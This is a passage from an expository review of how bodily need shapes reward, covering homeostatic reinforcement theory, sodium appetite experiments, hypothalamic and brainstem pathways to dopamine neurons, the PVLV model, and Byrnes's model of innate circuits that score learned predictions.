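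A reward of zero for water that bypasses the mouth is probably too low, since the mice studied by Grove and colleagues learned from such water. The model could add a slower signal from the gut or blood, but it would need a rule to avoid rewarding the same water twice.

Keramati and Gutkin leave open whether K̂ comes from evolution or experience, and it may come from both. According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, genes make sweet and salty tastes rewarding when the animal needs the nutrient, but an appetite for a particular vitamin seems to depend on learning which flavour is followed by feeling better.

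### Sodium appetite and the lithium mistake

Rats normally avoid very salty water, but they drink it eagerly when they are short of sodium. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, modelled this with a single bodily variable, the sodium level. Every 15 seconds, a simulated rat drinks from one of two bottles or does nothing. The taste supplies K̂, the drive formula turns it into reward, and the prediction error is

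δ = r − v − cost

where v is the learned value of choosing that bottle and the cost is the effort of drinking. The sodium that actually arrives then corrects the taste estimate:

K̂ ← K̂ + ε(K − K̂)

Here ε is a learning rate. K̂ starts above zero because sodium-depleted rats have a dopamine response to salt the first time they receive it.

The group adjusted the model to match one behavioural result. In a ten-minute test with sodium chloride and potassium chloride, depleted rats took only about 10% of their fluid from the potassium bottle. The group then compared the model's prediction errors with earlier measurements of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. The errors and the dopamine measurements both declined over ten infusions of sodium chloride into the mouth, and both were large for sodium chloride and lithium chloride but not for potassium chloride.

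Lithium activates the same taste fibres as sodium but does not correct a sodium shortage. Sodium-depleted rats drink the two equally, as expected if taste determines the reward, and so do the simulated rats. When the simulated rats can drink both salts, their estimate settles at about half of sodium's true value, because the taste delivers sodium only about half the time. They also drink more and take longer to reach the setpoint than simulated rats given sodium and potassium. If only lithium is available, the estimate falls almost to zero within 25 simulated minutes and they largely stop drinking. Duriez and colleagues offer these results as predictions for new experiments. Lithium can also make rats ill, which the model ignores, so real rats might stop drinking it for that reason instead.

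The match with dopamine is limited evidence for the model. The group scaled both the model and the recordings to 1 in a reference condition, so the comparison over ten infusions tests only one ratio. The recordings also came from only five or six rats. The difference between the salts follows almost directly from the assumption that lithium tastes like sodium and potassium doesn't. The model also produces slightly negative prediction errors for potassium, and for sodium once the rat has had enough, while the measured dopamine stayed at its baseline. The group suggests that the baseline may be too low for a dip to show. Because the model stores one learned value per bottle, it can't explain how rats reverse a learned aversion to salt as soon as they need it.

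A human study was less favourable to the theory. Morville, Madsen and colleagues (2021), in *Reward signalling in brainstem nuclei under fluctuating blood glucose*, scanned five volunteers on four days each. The volunteers fasted for at least 12 hours, drank either 10 or 75 grams of glucose, and then saw coloured crosses that predicted small squirts of sugar solution or water. If reward is a fall in need, the brain's prediction errors should shrink as blood glucose rises. But responses to better-than-expected outcomes grew in the parabrachial nucleus, the brainstem relay for taste. The sample was small, and the scans may have picked up more than reward because some parabrachial neurons signal fullness. Blood glucose is also only a rough measure of hunger.

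### Who sets the setpoint?

The setpoints and exponents must be specified before the drive formula can be used to calculate a value. The formula also adds degrees of temperature to grams of glucose, so in practice it needs a conversion rate for each variable. One of the referees called distance in this bodily space a "convenient fiction" that matches no biological property. Morville, Friston and colleagues, in *The Homeostatic Logic of Reward* (2018), likewise criticised the "unprincipled drive functions" in such theories.

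*Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) reports that moving the setpoint can abruptly change a simulated agent's best strategy in the same environment. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) answers the objection that such choices are arbitrary by pointing out that the body's survival depends on these variables. This argument rules out a body temperature setpoint of 45°C, but it doesn't determine how to weigh one degree of fever against a missed meal.

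Survival might provide the missing scale. Hulme, Morville and Gutkin (2019), in *Neurocomputational theories of homeostatic control*, suggest using survival constraints to address the theory's problems, and Yoshida and colleagues note that drive functions are compatible with curves of survival probability. Keramati and Gutkin had already proposed a related definition:

D(H) = −ln p(H)

where p(H) is how often members of the species are in state H once evolution has settled. A squared drive then corresponds to a bell curve around the setpoint, and every variable is on the same scale of rarity. But common states aren't always healthy ones. In a harsh habitat, most animals may be hungry most of the time, so the chance of survival seems a better basis than frequency. Either way, researchers would have to measure the curve before they fit the animal's behaviour, or the exponents would remain free.

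The brain may not contain a setpoint. In *Re SMTM negative feedback on negative feedback*, Byrnes describes the hypothalamic neurons most closely linked to hunger. A hormone from the empty stomach excites them, while hormones from the full gut and from fat cells inhibit them. The neurons in turn affect appetite, pain tolerance and heat production. Byrnes agrees that this is feedback control, but he sees no clear setpoint in it and no clear step that subtracts the current state from one. Body weight could be stable because opposing influences balance at a certain level, which biologists call a settling point.

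Keramati and Gutkin reply that the two descriptions are equivalent, because one can write an energy function for such a system with its minimum at the settling point. This reply defends the mathematics but weakens the theory as an explanation of where reward comes from. If drive is only a convenient description of the whole system, no particular cells need to compute it, and something else must produce the signal that reaches dopamine neurons. Duriez and colleagues name brainstem and forebrain neurons that sense sodium need, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how neural activity encodes the drive function.

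Researchers can't infer the setpoint from behaviour alone. When the journal's editors asked how the theory could explain obesity and drug-taking, Keramati and Gutkin added a bonus, T, to the reward from very tasty food. Suppose T is 100 and a portion supplies 10 units. If the portion takes the animal from its setpoint to 10 units above it, the total reward is −100 + 100 = 0, exactly as if the setpoint were 5 units higher. In general, a portion of K units gives a shift of T/(2K). The reward would also be the same if the animal had no bonus but underestimated its own level by 5 units. How much the animal eats therefore can't distinguish a bonus for taste from a higher setpoint or an underestimate of its own level. The bonus also conflicts with the original definition, which excluded rewards that don't come from need.

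Another assumption is that the drive is symmetrical, so an animal with too much stored energy should find it rewarding to use some up. *Optimizing Return Distributions* also considers a drive that counts only deficits, since a sated agent wouldn't deliberately make itself hungry again.

### Pain, threat, curiosity and play

Keramati and Gutkin limit their theory to rewards that depend on a regulated bodily variable and leave novelty and social reward as open problems.

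An agent could learn to treat threats as bad, since attacks damage its body. *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* tested an agent in Crafter, a survival game, with no goal except to keep its simulated body stable. The agent learned to find food and water, attack enemies and build shelters. But it could die and start again, while a mouse has to treat some dangers as bad before it first encounters them. Pain might work like taste, as a quick estimate of harm that the body hasn't fully suffered yet. The explanation would then depend mostly on which sensations innately count as harm and how much, which the drive formula doesn't specify.

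Yoshida and colleagues argue that curiosity, in the form of rewards for novelty and prediction errors, complements homeostatic rewards. An agent that has found water still has to look for food, and curiosity helps it explore. This design is sensible, but it adds a second source of reward. *Computational Foundations of Natural Intelligence* similarly puts homeostatic and reproductive rewards in one category and the rewards of exploration and play in another.

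The alternative is to add more setpoints. Yoshida and colleagues mention proposals that people treat financial goals as setpoints and that animals have one for social contact. The risk is that almost any pleasure can be made to fit, for example by saying that a beautiful view corrects a shortage of beautiful views. Byrnes makes this objection to a similar theory from the blog SlimeMoldTimeMold, in which correcting an error produces happiness. He prefers to call pleasure a signal that something good is happening, with the correction of a bodily imbalance as one important case. That avoids inventing needs but doesn't specify what counts as good. A new setpoint is more convincing if there is evidence for it apart from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, such as neurons whose activity grows the longer an animal goes without food or company.

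## How the hypothalamus and brainstem pass reward to dopamine neurons

Some neurons become more active as an animal's need for food or water grows. AgRP neurons in the hypothalamus, named after a peptide they release, become active when an animal goes without food, and exciting them makes a fed mouse eat. Neurons in the subfornical organ play the same role for water. Recent experiments suggest that these hunger and thirst neurons mostly set the strength of a reward signal that comes from elsewhere, rather than producing it themselves through a drop in their activity that excites dopamine neurons.

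### Water, ten minutes later

Researchers have traced this kind of signal furthest for water. In *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, Zachary Knight's laboratory in San Francisco imaged individual dopamine neurons in mice through small lenses implanted above the VTA. The mice went without water overnight and then drank for five minutes. As expected, 22% of the neurons became active while the mice licked. The team then took the bottle away, and about ten minutes after the start of drinking, 39% of the neurons became active.

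Water takes roughly ten minutes to reach the blood. When the mice drank a salt solution that dehydrates them, the neurons responded during the drinking but showed no late response. When the team pumped water straight into the stomach, the neurons did show the late response, which lasted about half an hour and was smaller if the mice had not been thirsty beforehand.

Drinking lowers the blood's osmolality, the concentration of dissolved particles, and raises its volume and pressure. Injections that helped to separate these effects showed that the brain senses osmolality for the slow part of water's reward. Water injected into the abdomen excited many dopamine neurons and concentrated salt inhibited many, in step with the blood's osmolality. Mannitol, a sugar alcohol, had the same effect as salt, so the neurons weren't responding to sodium in particular. Salt injected into a vein took effect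 within seconds. Substances that lowered the blood's volume or pressure had much weaker effects.

The signal reaches the VTA through the lateral hypothalamus. Neurons there release the inhibitory transmitter GABA onto other inhibitory neurons in the VTA, which frees the dopamine neurons to fire. The hypothalamic neurons became active after water entered the stomach, and stimulating their axons suppressed most of the inhibitory neurons in the VTA. When the team silenced the hypothalamic neurons before pumping in water, the late dopamine response disappeared.

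Thirst neurons had a different effect. Exciting them in mice that weren't thirsty made the animals drink eagerly, but it barely changed dopamine activity until water arrived. The response to the water was then larger, as it is in a dehydrated mouse. AgRP neurons did the same for nutrients. As a rough summary,

dopamine response ≈ gain(need) × evidence that the need is being met

The drive formula behaves similarly for small sips, because with a squared drive the reward from a sip is nearly proportional to the deficit. But the experiments compared only a few states of thirst, so they don't show exactly how the gain varies with thirst. They also don't establish whether the neurons respond to osmolality itself or to how fast it falls, and a theory in which reward comes from reducing a need requires a response to the fall. The start of the pathway is also unclear. Thirst neurons sense dehydration,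 but exciting them hardly affects dopamine, so the lateral hypothalamus must get at least part of its information about the blood from other cells.

Dopamine neurons that responded to water in the stomach usually also responded to water injected into the abdomen. But a neuron's response to water didn't predict its response to liquid food, and its response during licking didn't predict its response afterwards. The nucleus accumbens, where many models locate value learning, received dopamine during licking but not while water was in the gut. After the water was absorbed, the clearest dopamine release was inside the VTA.

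To test whether mice learn from the late signal, the team separated it from taste. Each time a mouse licked one flavoured solution, a pump delivered an equal volume of water to its stomach, while licking another flavour delivered salt water. The mice came to prefer the flavour paired with rehydration. In another version, they could drink for only ten minutes, so they absorbed most of the fluid after the bottle was removed. Silencing the VTA's dopamine neurons only after the bottle was removed still prevented the learning.

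This delay is far longer than the one second that dopamine could bridge in slices of mouse brain. Some trace of the flavour must therefore last for many minutes, perhaps as continued activity in other neurons, but the study didn't identify the trace.

### A signal that teaches flavours

Knight's laboratory then studied food. In *A lateralized pathway for associating nutrients with flavors*, a preprint revised in November 2025, Grove, Hakimi and colleagues used the same pump to pair one flavour with glucose and another with plain water. Over six days, normal mice raised their share of licks for the glucose flavour from 35% to 81%. Mice whose VTA dopamine neurons the team silenced during training ended at 53%, barely above their starting share. Silencing did not make mice eat less of the foods whose calories they already knew.

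The same silencing did not affect learning about illness. Mice that were made sick by a lithium chloride injection after tasting a new flavour learned to avoid the flavour with or without dopamine from the VTA.

Illness signals take a separate route, through the parabrachial nucleus in the brainstem. In an experiment from Ilana Witten's laboratory at Princeton, described in The Transmitter, stimulating the parabrachial neurons that signal sickness reactivated amygdala neurons that had responded to a new flavour, but not those that had responded to a familiar one. The reactivated neurons later represented the flavour more strongly. A brainstem signal can therefore drive learning about bad food in the amygdala, and the lithium result suggests that this learning doesn't need dopamine from the VTA.

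The dopamine that matters for nutrients also goes to the amygdala. When Grove and colleagues pumped liquid food into the stomach, dopamine rose within about a minute in the basolateral amygdala, but not in the accumbens core or the dorsolateral striatum. The rise was about three times as large in the front (anterior) part as in the rear. The rear part responded to lithium and to a bacterial toxin instead.

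The sugar signal depends on SGLT1, a molecule that carries glucose from the intestine into the body. Sugars that activate SGLT1 raised dopamine in the anterior basolateral amygdala, while fructose, which does not activate it, had no effect. Blocking SGLT1 in the gut abolished the response to glucose. Only 11% of all VTA dopamine neurons responded to food in the stomach, compared with 61% of those that make the peptide cholecystokinin. The cholecystokinin neurons project mainly to the basolateral amygdala.

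The team then replaced the nutrients with laser stimulation of dopamine axons. Mice drank two flavoured solutions without calories, and the laser followed one of them with a delay of 20 seconds, to imitate the gut's slow response. Stimulation in the anterior basolateral amygdala made mice prefer the flavour paired with the laser. Stimulation in the posterior basolateral amygdala, the neighbouring central amygdala or the accumbens did not, and stimulation in the dorsolateral striatum reduced the preference.

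Yet mice would not press a lever to stimulate the anterior basolateral amygdala, and the stimulation didn't change how much they ate. Stimulating the central amygdala or the accumbens increased eating and drinking already under way, but didn't teach the mice to prefer a flavour.

Dopamine in the anterior basolateral amygdala changed only what the mouse had learned about a flavour. A general reward should have strengthened whatever the mouse had just done, including pressing the lever. The dopamine therefore looks like a supervisory signal for one circuit, similar to the one in the salivation reflex. The taste circuit has to estimate how nutritious the food is, and a minute or so later the gut provides a better estimate. This second estimate can serve as ground truth because it comes from sensors in the intestine and doesn't depend on what the mouse expected to eat.

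Recordings from the amygdala support this interpretation. In the anterior part, 58% of the neurons with D1 dopamine receptors became active within seconds of the mouse licking sucrose. They responded similarly to sucralose, a sweetener without calories. Sucrose delivered straight into the stomach also activated them, but slowly, so the same population receives both taste and gut signals. Within one session, their responses to sucralose declined while those to sucrose held steady, as expected if the gut were correcting an estimate based on sweetness. Silencing these neurons prevented mice from learning which flavour had calories, but hungry mice still ate normally.

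Calling the signal supervisory is still an interpretation. Grove and colleagues leave open whether the dopamine drives the association or only permits it. It would help to know whether dopamine release shrinks once the flavour predicts the nutrients, as an error signal should, or stays the same, as a copy of the correct answer would. A reward that reaches only the taste circuit could also produce these results. If the circuit outputs only an estimate of how nutritious a flavour is, rewarding a high estimate may differ little from indicating that the estimate should have been higher. The failure of self-stimulation matters more than the label because it means that an innate signal about food can train one part of the brain without reinforcing behaviour in general.

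In pilot experiments, mice did not learn to associate a flavour with nutrients that reached the stomach at a different time, whereas learning about illness tolerates long delays. Grove and colleagues suggest that the amygdala links flavours to nutrients and that the accumbens then links places and sounds to flavours. On this account, gut signals make a flavour valuable, and the flavour can then serve as the quick reward used in standard dopamine experiments.

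The dopamine response was also much stronger on the left, where liquid food raised dopamine in the basolateral amygdala by 18%, compared with 5% on the right. Brain scans of people after a milkshake or a glucose drink also pointed to the left basolateral amygdala. The vagus nerve, which carries signals from the gut, doesn't explain the difference, since cutting it on the left or right roughly halved the response without affecting one side of the brain more than the other. Measuring only the right side could easily underestimate the signal.

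### Hunger changes the response to cues

Dopamine neurons respond to cues long before anything reaches the gut, and an animal's needs change these responses too. Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025), in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, trained mice to poke their noses into one port for food after one tone and into another for water after a second tone. After a night without food, the mice completed 68% of food trials and 29% of water trials. After a night without water, these percentages were almost exactly reversed.

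Most of the dopamine neurons responded to both tones, 72% of them in hungry mice and 62% in thirsty mice, and those that responded strongly to one tone tended to respond strongly to the other. Need changed the size of the responses, so this pattern does not seem to come from hunger acting on a special set of dopamine neurons for food. Exciting AgRP neurons in mice that had eaten and drunk freely made dopamine neurons respond even more to the food tone than they did in real hunger, but did not change their response to the water tone.

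The choice between food and water must therefore happen largely upstream of these neurons or at their inputs. In the predictive map described earlier, hunger would raise R(food) and leave R(water) unchanged, so the mice would not need retraining on the tones.

AgRP neurons have no direct connection to the VTA. Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026) looked for the indirect route in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*. Exciting AgRP neurons did not by itself cause a sustained rise in dopamine in the accumbens, but it made the dopamine response to food much larger. In brain slices prepared an hour after exciting the AgRP neurons, inhibitory signals reached dopamine neurons less than half as often as in control mice (0.62 times a second against 1.32). Excitatory signals did not change, so hunger seems to act on dopamine neurons by reducing their inhibition.

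The team then stimulated AgRP axons in six of the regions they reach. Stimulation in the paraventricular hypothalamus increased the dopamine response to food the most. Stimulation in the lateral hypothalamus had little effect, even though that region has a large projection to dopamine neurons. In the paraventricular hypothalamus, AgRP neurons release neuropeptide Y, which inhibits cells that carry the Y1 receptor. Silencing those cells directly also increased the response to food. So hunger and absorbed water seem to take different routes through the hypothalamus, although the hunger study measured how much hunger amplifies responses to food, while the water study traced the water signal itself.

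It's puzzling that reduced inhibition has such a selective effect. It should make dopamine neurons respond more to everything, but exciting AgRP neurons reduced their response to cocaine. Bacharach and colleagues suggest that hunger may act on food-specific dopamine neurons, or may strengthen food-related inputs to neurons that respond to many rewards. Mamaligas and colleagues found overlapping responses, which favour the second explanation, but stronger food inputs still don't explain the weaker response to cocaine.

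The dopamine response that hunger amplifies is at least partly learned. When mice with active AgRP neurons first encountered chocolate-flavoured pellets, their dopamine response was modest, but it was much larger on the second day. Even for a hungry mouse, the sight and smell of a new food apparently carry little reward until the mouse has eaten it.

Dopamine affected current behaviour as well as learning. Silencing dopamine neurons for five minutes, starting when food appeared, reduced eating over the next half hour, but silencing them from the tenth to the fifteenth minute had no effect.

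Work on flavour learning gives another reason to doubt that reward is simply a fall in the activity of hunger (AgRP) neurons. Mice prefer flavours that have been paired with such a fall, but *AgRP neuron activity promotes associations between sensory and nutritive signals to guide flavor preference* (2023) reports that steady AgRP activity during intake strengthened learning about flavours and nutrients. If the fall were the teaching signal, steady activity should have weakened that learning. The result is more consistent with AgRP activity amplifying nutrient signals than with relief from hunger acting as the reward.

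### Hunger turns down the response to threat

Hungry animals also take more risks, and part of the reason may lie in the tail of the striatum, where dopamine responds to threats. In *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling in the tail of striatum*, Kamath, Lodder and colleagues (2025) put an unfamiliar object in an arena familiar to the mice. Hungry mice approached the object no more often than sated ones, but they stayed longer and spent less of that time in a cautious posture with their tails behind them. In a separate test, a fake predator charged at the mice as they collected food. Sated mice almost stopped collecting, while hungry mice continued.

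Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose each time a mouse backed away from the object. The rise was similar in hungry and sated mice at first, but it faded faster over repeated visits in hungry mice. Stimulating the dopamine neurons whenever a hungry mouse came near the object, at a strength that matched the response to a foot shock, made the mice explore the object less but did not change how much they ate. Exciting AgRP neurons in sated mice lowered the dopamine response and made the mice bolder, and inhibiting AgRP neurons in hungry mice did the opposite.

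These results conflict somewhat with those of Greenstreet and colleagues, whose stimulation in the same region never made mice avoid anything. The two could be compatible if this dopamine makes a mouse more wary of something it already finds suspicious but can't make a harmless place frightening. Kamath and colleagues also saw the signal rise when mice ate unexpected chocolate pellets, so it isn't purely about threat.

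AgRP neurons reach this region through several connections, including one in the lateral hypothalamus. So the same hunger neurons can strengthen the dopamine response to food in one part of the striatum and weaken the response to danger in another. A theory with only one reward number could reproduce the bolder behaviour by making food worth more, but it would not predict a weaker response to an object unrelated to food.

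### Pain and disappointment

Most dopamine neurons pause firing after something bad happens. *A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine* (Mollick, Hazy and colleagues, 2020) reviews evidence that these pauses come mainly from the lateral habenula, a small structure beside the thalamus. Its neurons fire about 20 to 30 times a second at rest, more after bad outcomes and less after good ones.

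Pain signals from a foot shock reach the habenula through the spinal cord and related structures. Habenula neurons are excitatory, so they silence dopamine neurons indirectly. They excite the rostromedial tegmental nucleus, a tiny cluster of inhibitory neurons in the brainstem, which interrupts the dopamine neurons' steady firing of about five spikes a second. The parabrachial nucleus also connects directly to this cluster, so some pain signals can probably bypass the habenula.

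When an expected reward fails to arrive, signals from the striatum pass through the pallidum, a neighbouring structure in the forebrain, and excite the habenula. Food lowers habenula activity, possibly through a direct connection from the lateral hypothalamus.

Habenula neurons appear to respond the same way to a shock and to the absence of expected juice, and both events produce the same pause in dopamine neurons. Pain is an innate signal, whereas the response to missing juice depends on a learned prediction. Researchers can't tell which of the two caused a pause by recording the pause alone, so they have to record upstream, before the signals merge.

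A small minority of dopamine neurons instead respond to bad events with a burst, including some that project to the tail of the striatum. A few habenula axons connect directly to dopamine neurons, which might explain a few of these bursts. But in one study that Mollick and colleagues cite, only 2 of 103 dopamine neurons increased their firing when experimenters stimulated the habenula.

### PVLV: separate circuits for bursts and dips

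Mollick and colleagues built these routes into a model called PVLV, for "primary value, learned value" (pronounced "Pavlov"). They wanted to explain how known brain structures produce something like a reward prediction error, and why the activity of dopamine neurons differs from what the simple theory predicts.

The learned-value system is in the amygdala and responds to cues. The primary-value system is in the ventral striatum and learns when to expect the reward itself. Its name can mislead, because the striatum doesn't produce primary reward in the model. It produces a prediction that cancels the reward's effect on dopamine neurons. Leaving out punishments and scaling factors, the model works roughly like this:

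burst = [A_t − A_{t−1}]₊ + [r − P]₊

dip = [P − r]₊

A is the amygdala's output, r is the primary reward and P is the reward that the striatum expects at that moment. The brackets with a plus sign set negative values to zero, so a rise in the amygdala's output causes a burst, but a fall has no effect. In the model, this step takes place in the pedunculopontine nucleus, a brainstem region with connections to dopamine neurons.

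| Event | Route in the model | Effect on dopamine |
|---|---|---|
| Odour that predicts water | Amygdala, then pedunculopontine nucleus | Burst |
| Unexpected water | Reward input direct to the VTA | Burst |
| Expected water | Striatum blocks the effect of the reward input | Little change |
| Expected water doesn't come | Striatum, then habenula | Dip |
| Foot shock | Punishment input to the habenula | Dip |

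TD learning uses the same set of values to create the response to the odour and to cancel the response to the water, whereas PVLV uses different synapses to learn the two. The burst at the odour can therefore grow before the burst at the water has shrunk, as it does in animals. The error also doesn't have to move backwards through the delay, which fits the fact that Jeong and colleagues looked for such a movement and did not find it.

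Learning in the amygdala follows the rule

Δw = ε × x_{t−1} × (1 + |δ|) × (y_t − y_{t−1})

Here w is the strength of a synapse, ε is the learning rate, x is the activity of the cue, y is the activity of the amygdala neuron and δ is the dopamine signal. Suppose the odour has an activity of 1, and unexpected water raises the neuron's activity from 0 to 1 and produces a dopamine signal of 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the synapse grows by 0.1 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2. Once the odour alone can activate the neuron, the water adds less to its activity and the synapse grows more slowly.

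In this rule, dopamine mainly affects the speed of learning, though it also adjusts the neuron's activity. A fixed input that activates the amygdala neuron when the water arrives provides much of the direction of learning. This input works as a supervisory signal because it supplies the activity that the odour should have produced before the water arrived. In the striatum, by contrast, the dopamine signal itself determines whether a synapse strengthens or weakens, with opposite effects on D1 and D2 neurons.

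The model keeps four kinds of reward and four kinds of punishment separate in the amygdala and striatum, and combines them only at the habenula and the dopamine neurons. It also has separate neurons for evidence that an outcome will come and evidence that it won't. When a reward stops coming, the model mostly keeps the original association and learns an exception tied to the surroundings. This explains why animals relearn quickly and why an extinguished response often returns in a different place.

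### What PVLV reproduces

One of the twelve PVLV simulations deals with rewards that come at the wrong time. When juice comes late, monkeys' dopamine neurons pause at the usual time and then fire when the juice arrives. When it comes early, they fire on its arrival but don't pause at the usual time. In the simplest prediction-error model, they would pause in both cases. In PVLV, an early reward clears the expectation, so P is already zero at the usual time.

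Another simulation deals with a cue that signals the absence of an expected reward. The cue by itself causes a dip in dopamine activity, but no burst follows when nothing bad happens, either in the model or in experiments on monkeys. A simple prediction-error theory implies that there should be a burst, because the cue would create an expectation of something bad. For punishments, the model reproduces pauses that persist even when an air puff is fully predictable, and only a weak burst when an expected air puff doesn't come.

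Some of these successes were nearly built into the model. Its pauses for predictable air puffs persist because the modellers limited how much the striatum can cancel them. They reproduced the effect of longer delays by weakening the input that keeps time. The comparisons with recordings are mostly qualitative, and the modellers call their division of striatal neurons into eight types speculative. They argue that they had few major choices because the model had to match a range of behaviour and anatomy. That may be true of the overall layout, but it is less convincing for the strengths of individual connections.

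The experiments by Campbell and colleagues support part of PVLV's design. Silencing the lateral accumbens increased the dopamine response to expected water, as expected if this region normally cancels that response. But it also weakened the response to the odour, which PVLV attributes mainly to the amygdala. And the dopamine neurons responded to both rises and falls in the accumbens's D1 activity, whereas PVLV calculates change in the pedunculopontine nucleus and passes on only increases. PVLV has a pathway from the striatum through the habenula that can encourage bursts, which could explain some of these results, but the accumbens probably contributes more to cue responses than it does in the model.

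PVLV also does not fit the newer results, because every part of the model that learns from dopamine receives the same signal. The model includes a second dopamine unit that fires for bad events, but nothing learns from its output. The model therefore lacks a dopamine signal like the one in the anterior basolateral amygdala, which drives learning about flavours without reinforcing lever presses.

### The inputs that the modeller sets

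The modeller controls what happens in a simulation by setting five groups of input units. One group specifies which reward arrives and when, and a second specifies the same for punishments. The third represents the cues and the fourth the surroundings. The fifth is a clock with a separate pattern for each pairing of cue and outcome. It stands in for the orbitofrontal cortex, on the hypothesis that this area keeps track of when a reward is due. The modeller stops the clock by hand when the reward comes early.

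The PVLV diagram shows the lateral hypothalamus as one source of the reward input, but the model does not represent thirst, blood or the gut. In the model, water has the same effect on a dehydrated mouse as on one that has just drunk its fill, unless the modeller changes the input. This limitation matters when an animal suddenly needs salt, the case Byrnes uses to criticise the model. PVLV describes in detail which cells might turn reward into bursts and dips in dopamine firing, but it does not specify what the brain senses or how it computes reward from that.

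Results from Knight's laboratory suggest a possible replacement for the hand-set reward input for water. Osmolality would supply the signal, thirst neurons would set its gain, and the lateral hypothalamus would pass the result to the VTA. PVLV would also need a much longer memory for what the mouse had tasted, because the dopamine response to absorbed water begins about ten minutes after the first sip. A typical trial in the model lasts half a second, divided into five steps, and the traces in its striatum that link a cue to later dopamine imitate biological traces that last about two seconds.

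## An innate evaluator that scores learned predictions

The circuits that Knight's laboratory traced respond to things the body can sense directly, such as the concentration of the blood. People also act on thoughts about things that haven't happened yet. Someone who feels cold may think of a sweater upstairs and go to get it, although the body can't sense its warmth until it is on. Steven Byrnes has proposed a model of how innate circuits could evaluate such a thought. He published it in 2022 as a series of online posts, which he was still revising in 2026.

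### Why innate circuits can't read a learned model

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes divides the brain into parts that learn from scratch and parts that don't. By his definition, a region learns from scratch if its outputs help the animal no more often than chance until it has learned something. An artificial neural network with random starting weights also fits this definition, as does an empty flash drive. He classifies the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum as learning from scratch and calls them the Learning Subsystem. They make up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. The rest, which he calls the Steering Subsystem, works from birth and consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, along with the habenula and parts of the pallidum.

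For a brain region that learns from scratch, the genome specifies the learning algorithm, the large-scale wiring and settings such as learning rates, but it can't specify what the region will learn. An adult's cortex may contain neurons that represent debt or soy sauce, but which neurons do so depends on that person's life. Evolution therefore can't have built a connection from the debt neurons to a circuit for worry.

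The same problem arises with simple sights. A dark shape expanding overhead often means a diving bird, and mice have an innate brainstem circuit that makes them run from it. The visual cortex may also learn to recognise the shape, but in neurons that differ from mouse to mouse. Byrnes thinks this is why the Steering Subsystem has its own sensory areas, including the superior colliculus for vision and a taste centre in the lower brainstem. There, the genome can connect a hardwired detector to a hardwired reaction.

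Separate senses can detect birds and bitter tastes, but not the idea of a sweater upstairs. Only the learned model contains that idea, so something has to translate it into a form that innate circuits can use.

### A scorecard with fixed entries

In Byrnes's model, learned circuits called Thought Assessors translate activity in the cortex into predictions of signals from the Steering Subsystem. Each one predicts a single signal, such as the signal for a sweet taste, goosebumps, crying or the release of the stress hormone cortisol. It can use any activity in the cortex as input, including the activity of neurons that represent an idea.

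Byrnes calls the full set of predictions a scorecard. Its entries are innate and the same in everyone, but each person learns which thoughts produce high scores. The scorecard has an entry for goosebumps, for example, but none for a learned concept such as debt. The thought of eating candy right now produces a high score for sweetness before the person tastes any. The thought of kittens shivering in the rain may produce a high score for crying, if similar thoughts have led to tears before. The innate circuits can use these scores without having any concept of candy or kittens.

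The Steering Subsystem combines the scorecard with its own information about pain, hunger and so on, and applies innate rules to the result. It then releases hormones, triggers reflexes and sends each Thought Assessor a supervisory signal. It also assigns the current thought an overall value, which Byrnes calls valence. A thought with positive valence stays active and can control behaviour, while a thought with negative valence is replaced by another.

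The innate circuits can train the assessors because they only need to supply the right answer afterwards. A circuit that detects electric shocks can't predict one, but after a shock it can signal that the assessor for freezing should already have been active. Each innate signal trains its assessor this way, as in the salivation example. The taste estimate in the homeostatic theory, K̂, is similar but covers a single quantity. It predicts how a drink will affect the body before the water takes effect.

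### How a short prediction becomes a long one

At the core of each assessor is a short-term predictor, a circuit that learns to output a signal a fraction of a second before it arrives. Byrnes uses 0.3 seconds as an example. Let c be the context, meaning everything the predictor receives from the rest of the brain, and F(c) its output. When the target T arrives 0.3 seconds later, learning moves the output towards it at a learning rate α:

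F(c) ← F(c) + α[T − F(c)]

This would be enough for flinching, but not for preparing to eat lunch. To extend the prediction, Byrnes puts the predictor in a loop with an innate circuit that determines its target:

T = R in override mode

T = F(c′) in defer-to-predictor mode

In override mode, innate circuitry supplies the ground truth, R. In defer-to-predictor mode, the predictor's own output in the new context, c′, becomes its target, and the body also acts on that output.

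Byrnes's main example is the production of digestive enzymes. If a person is eating and has too few enzymes, the innate circuit overrides the predictor and increases production. If production has continued for a long time without food, the circuit overrides the predictor and stops production. Otherwise, the predictor's output determines how much the body makes.

Suppose the output can range from 0 to 10, and a diner sits in a restaurant for five minutes with nothing changing. The predictor's output and target are both 2, so there is no error and it learns nothing. Then the food comes and the innate circuit overrides the output with 10. If α is 0.5, the output for this context rises to 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6. The next time the diner sits at the same table, the same context goes into the same function, so the output is 6 from the start, five minutes before the food comes.

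In real situations the context changes, and when the diner smells soup and the predictor's output jumps from 2 to 6, the new output becomes the target for the old one. This is TD learning with no reward at that step and no discounting. If predictions moved back only one 0.3-second step at a time, planning a holiday a month ahead would require about 10 million previous holidays. Byrnes's solution is that part of the context lasts. The idea of getting lunch is active on the bus to the restaurant and still active at the first bite, so whatever the predictor learns about that idea from the bite also applies on the bus.

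This would explain why Jeong and colleagues didn't find an error moving step by step from the reward to the cue. But it requires the cortex to supply an idea that spans the delay. Namboodiri's complaint about freely chosen states applies here too, because a modeller can always assume that a suitable idea was active.

The loop also has to handle interruptions. If a phone alarm reminds someone of an appointment while they are doing algebra, the thought of the appointment is not evidence about whether taking a square root was a good idea. Byrnes suggests that the learning rate briefly drops to zero then, so the person can return to the algebra later with its value unchanged. He attributes this to pauses in the firing of cholinergic interneurons, a small class of cells in the striatum.

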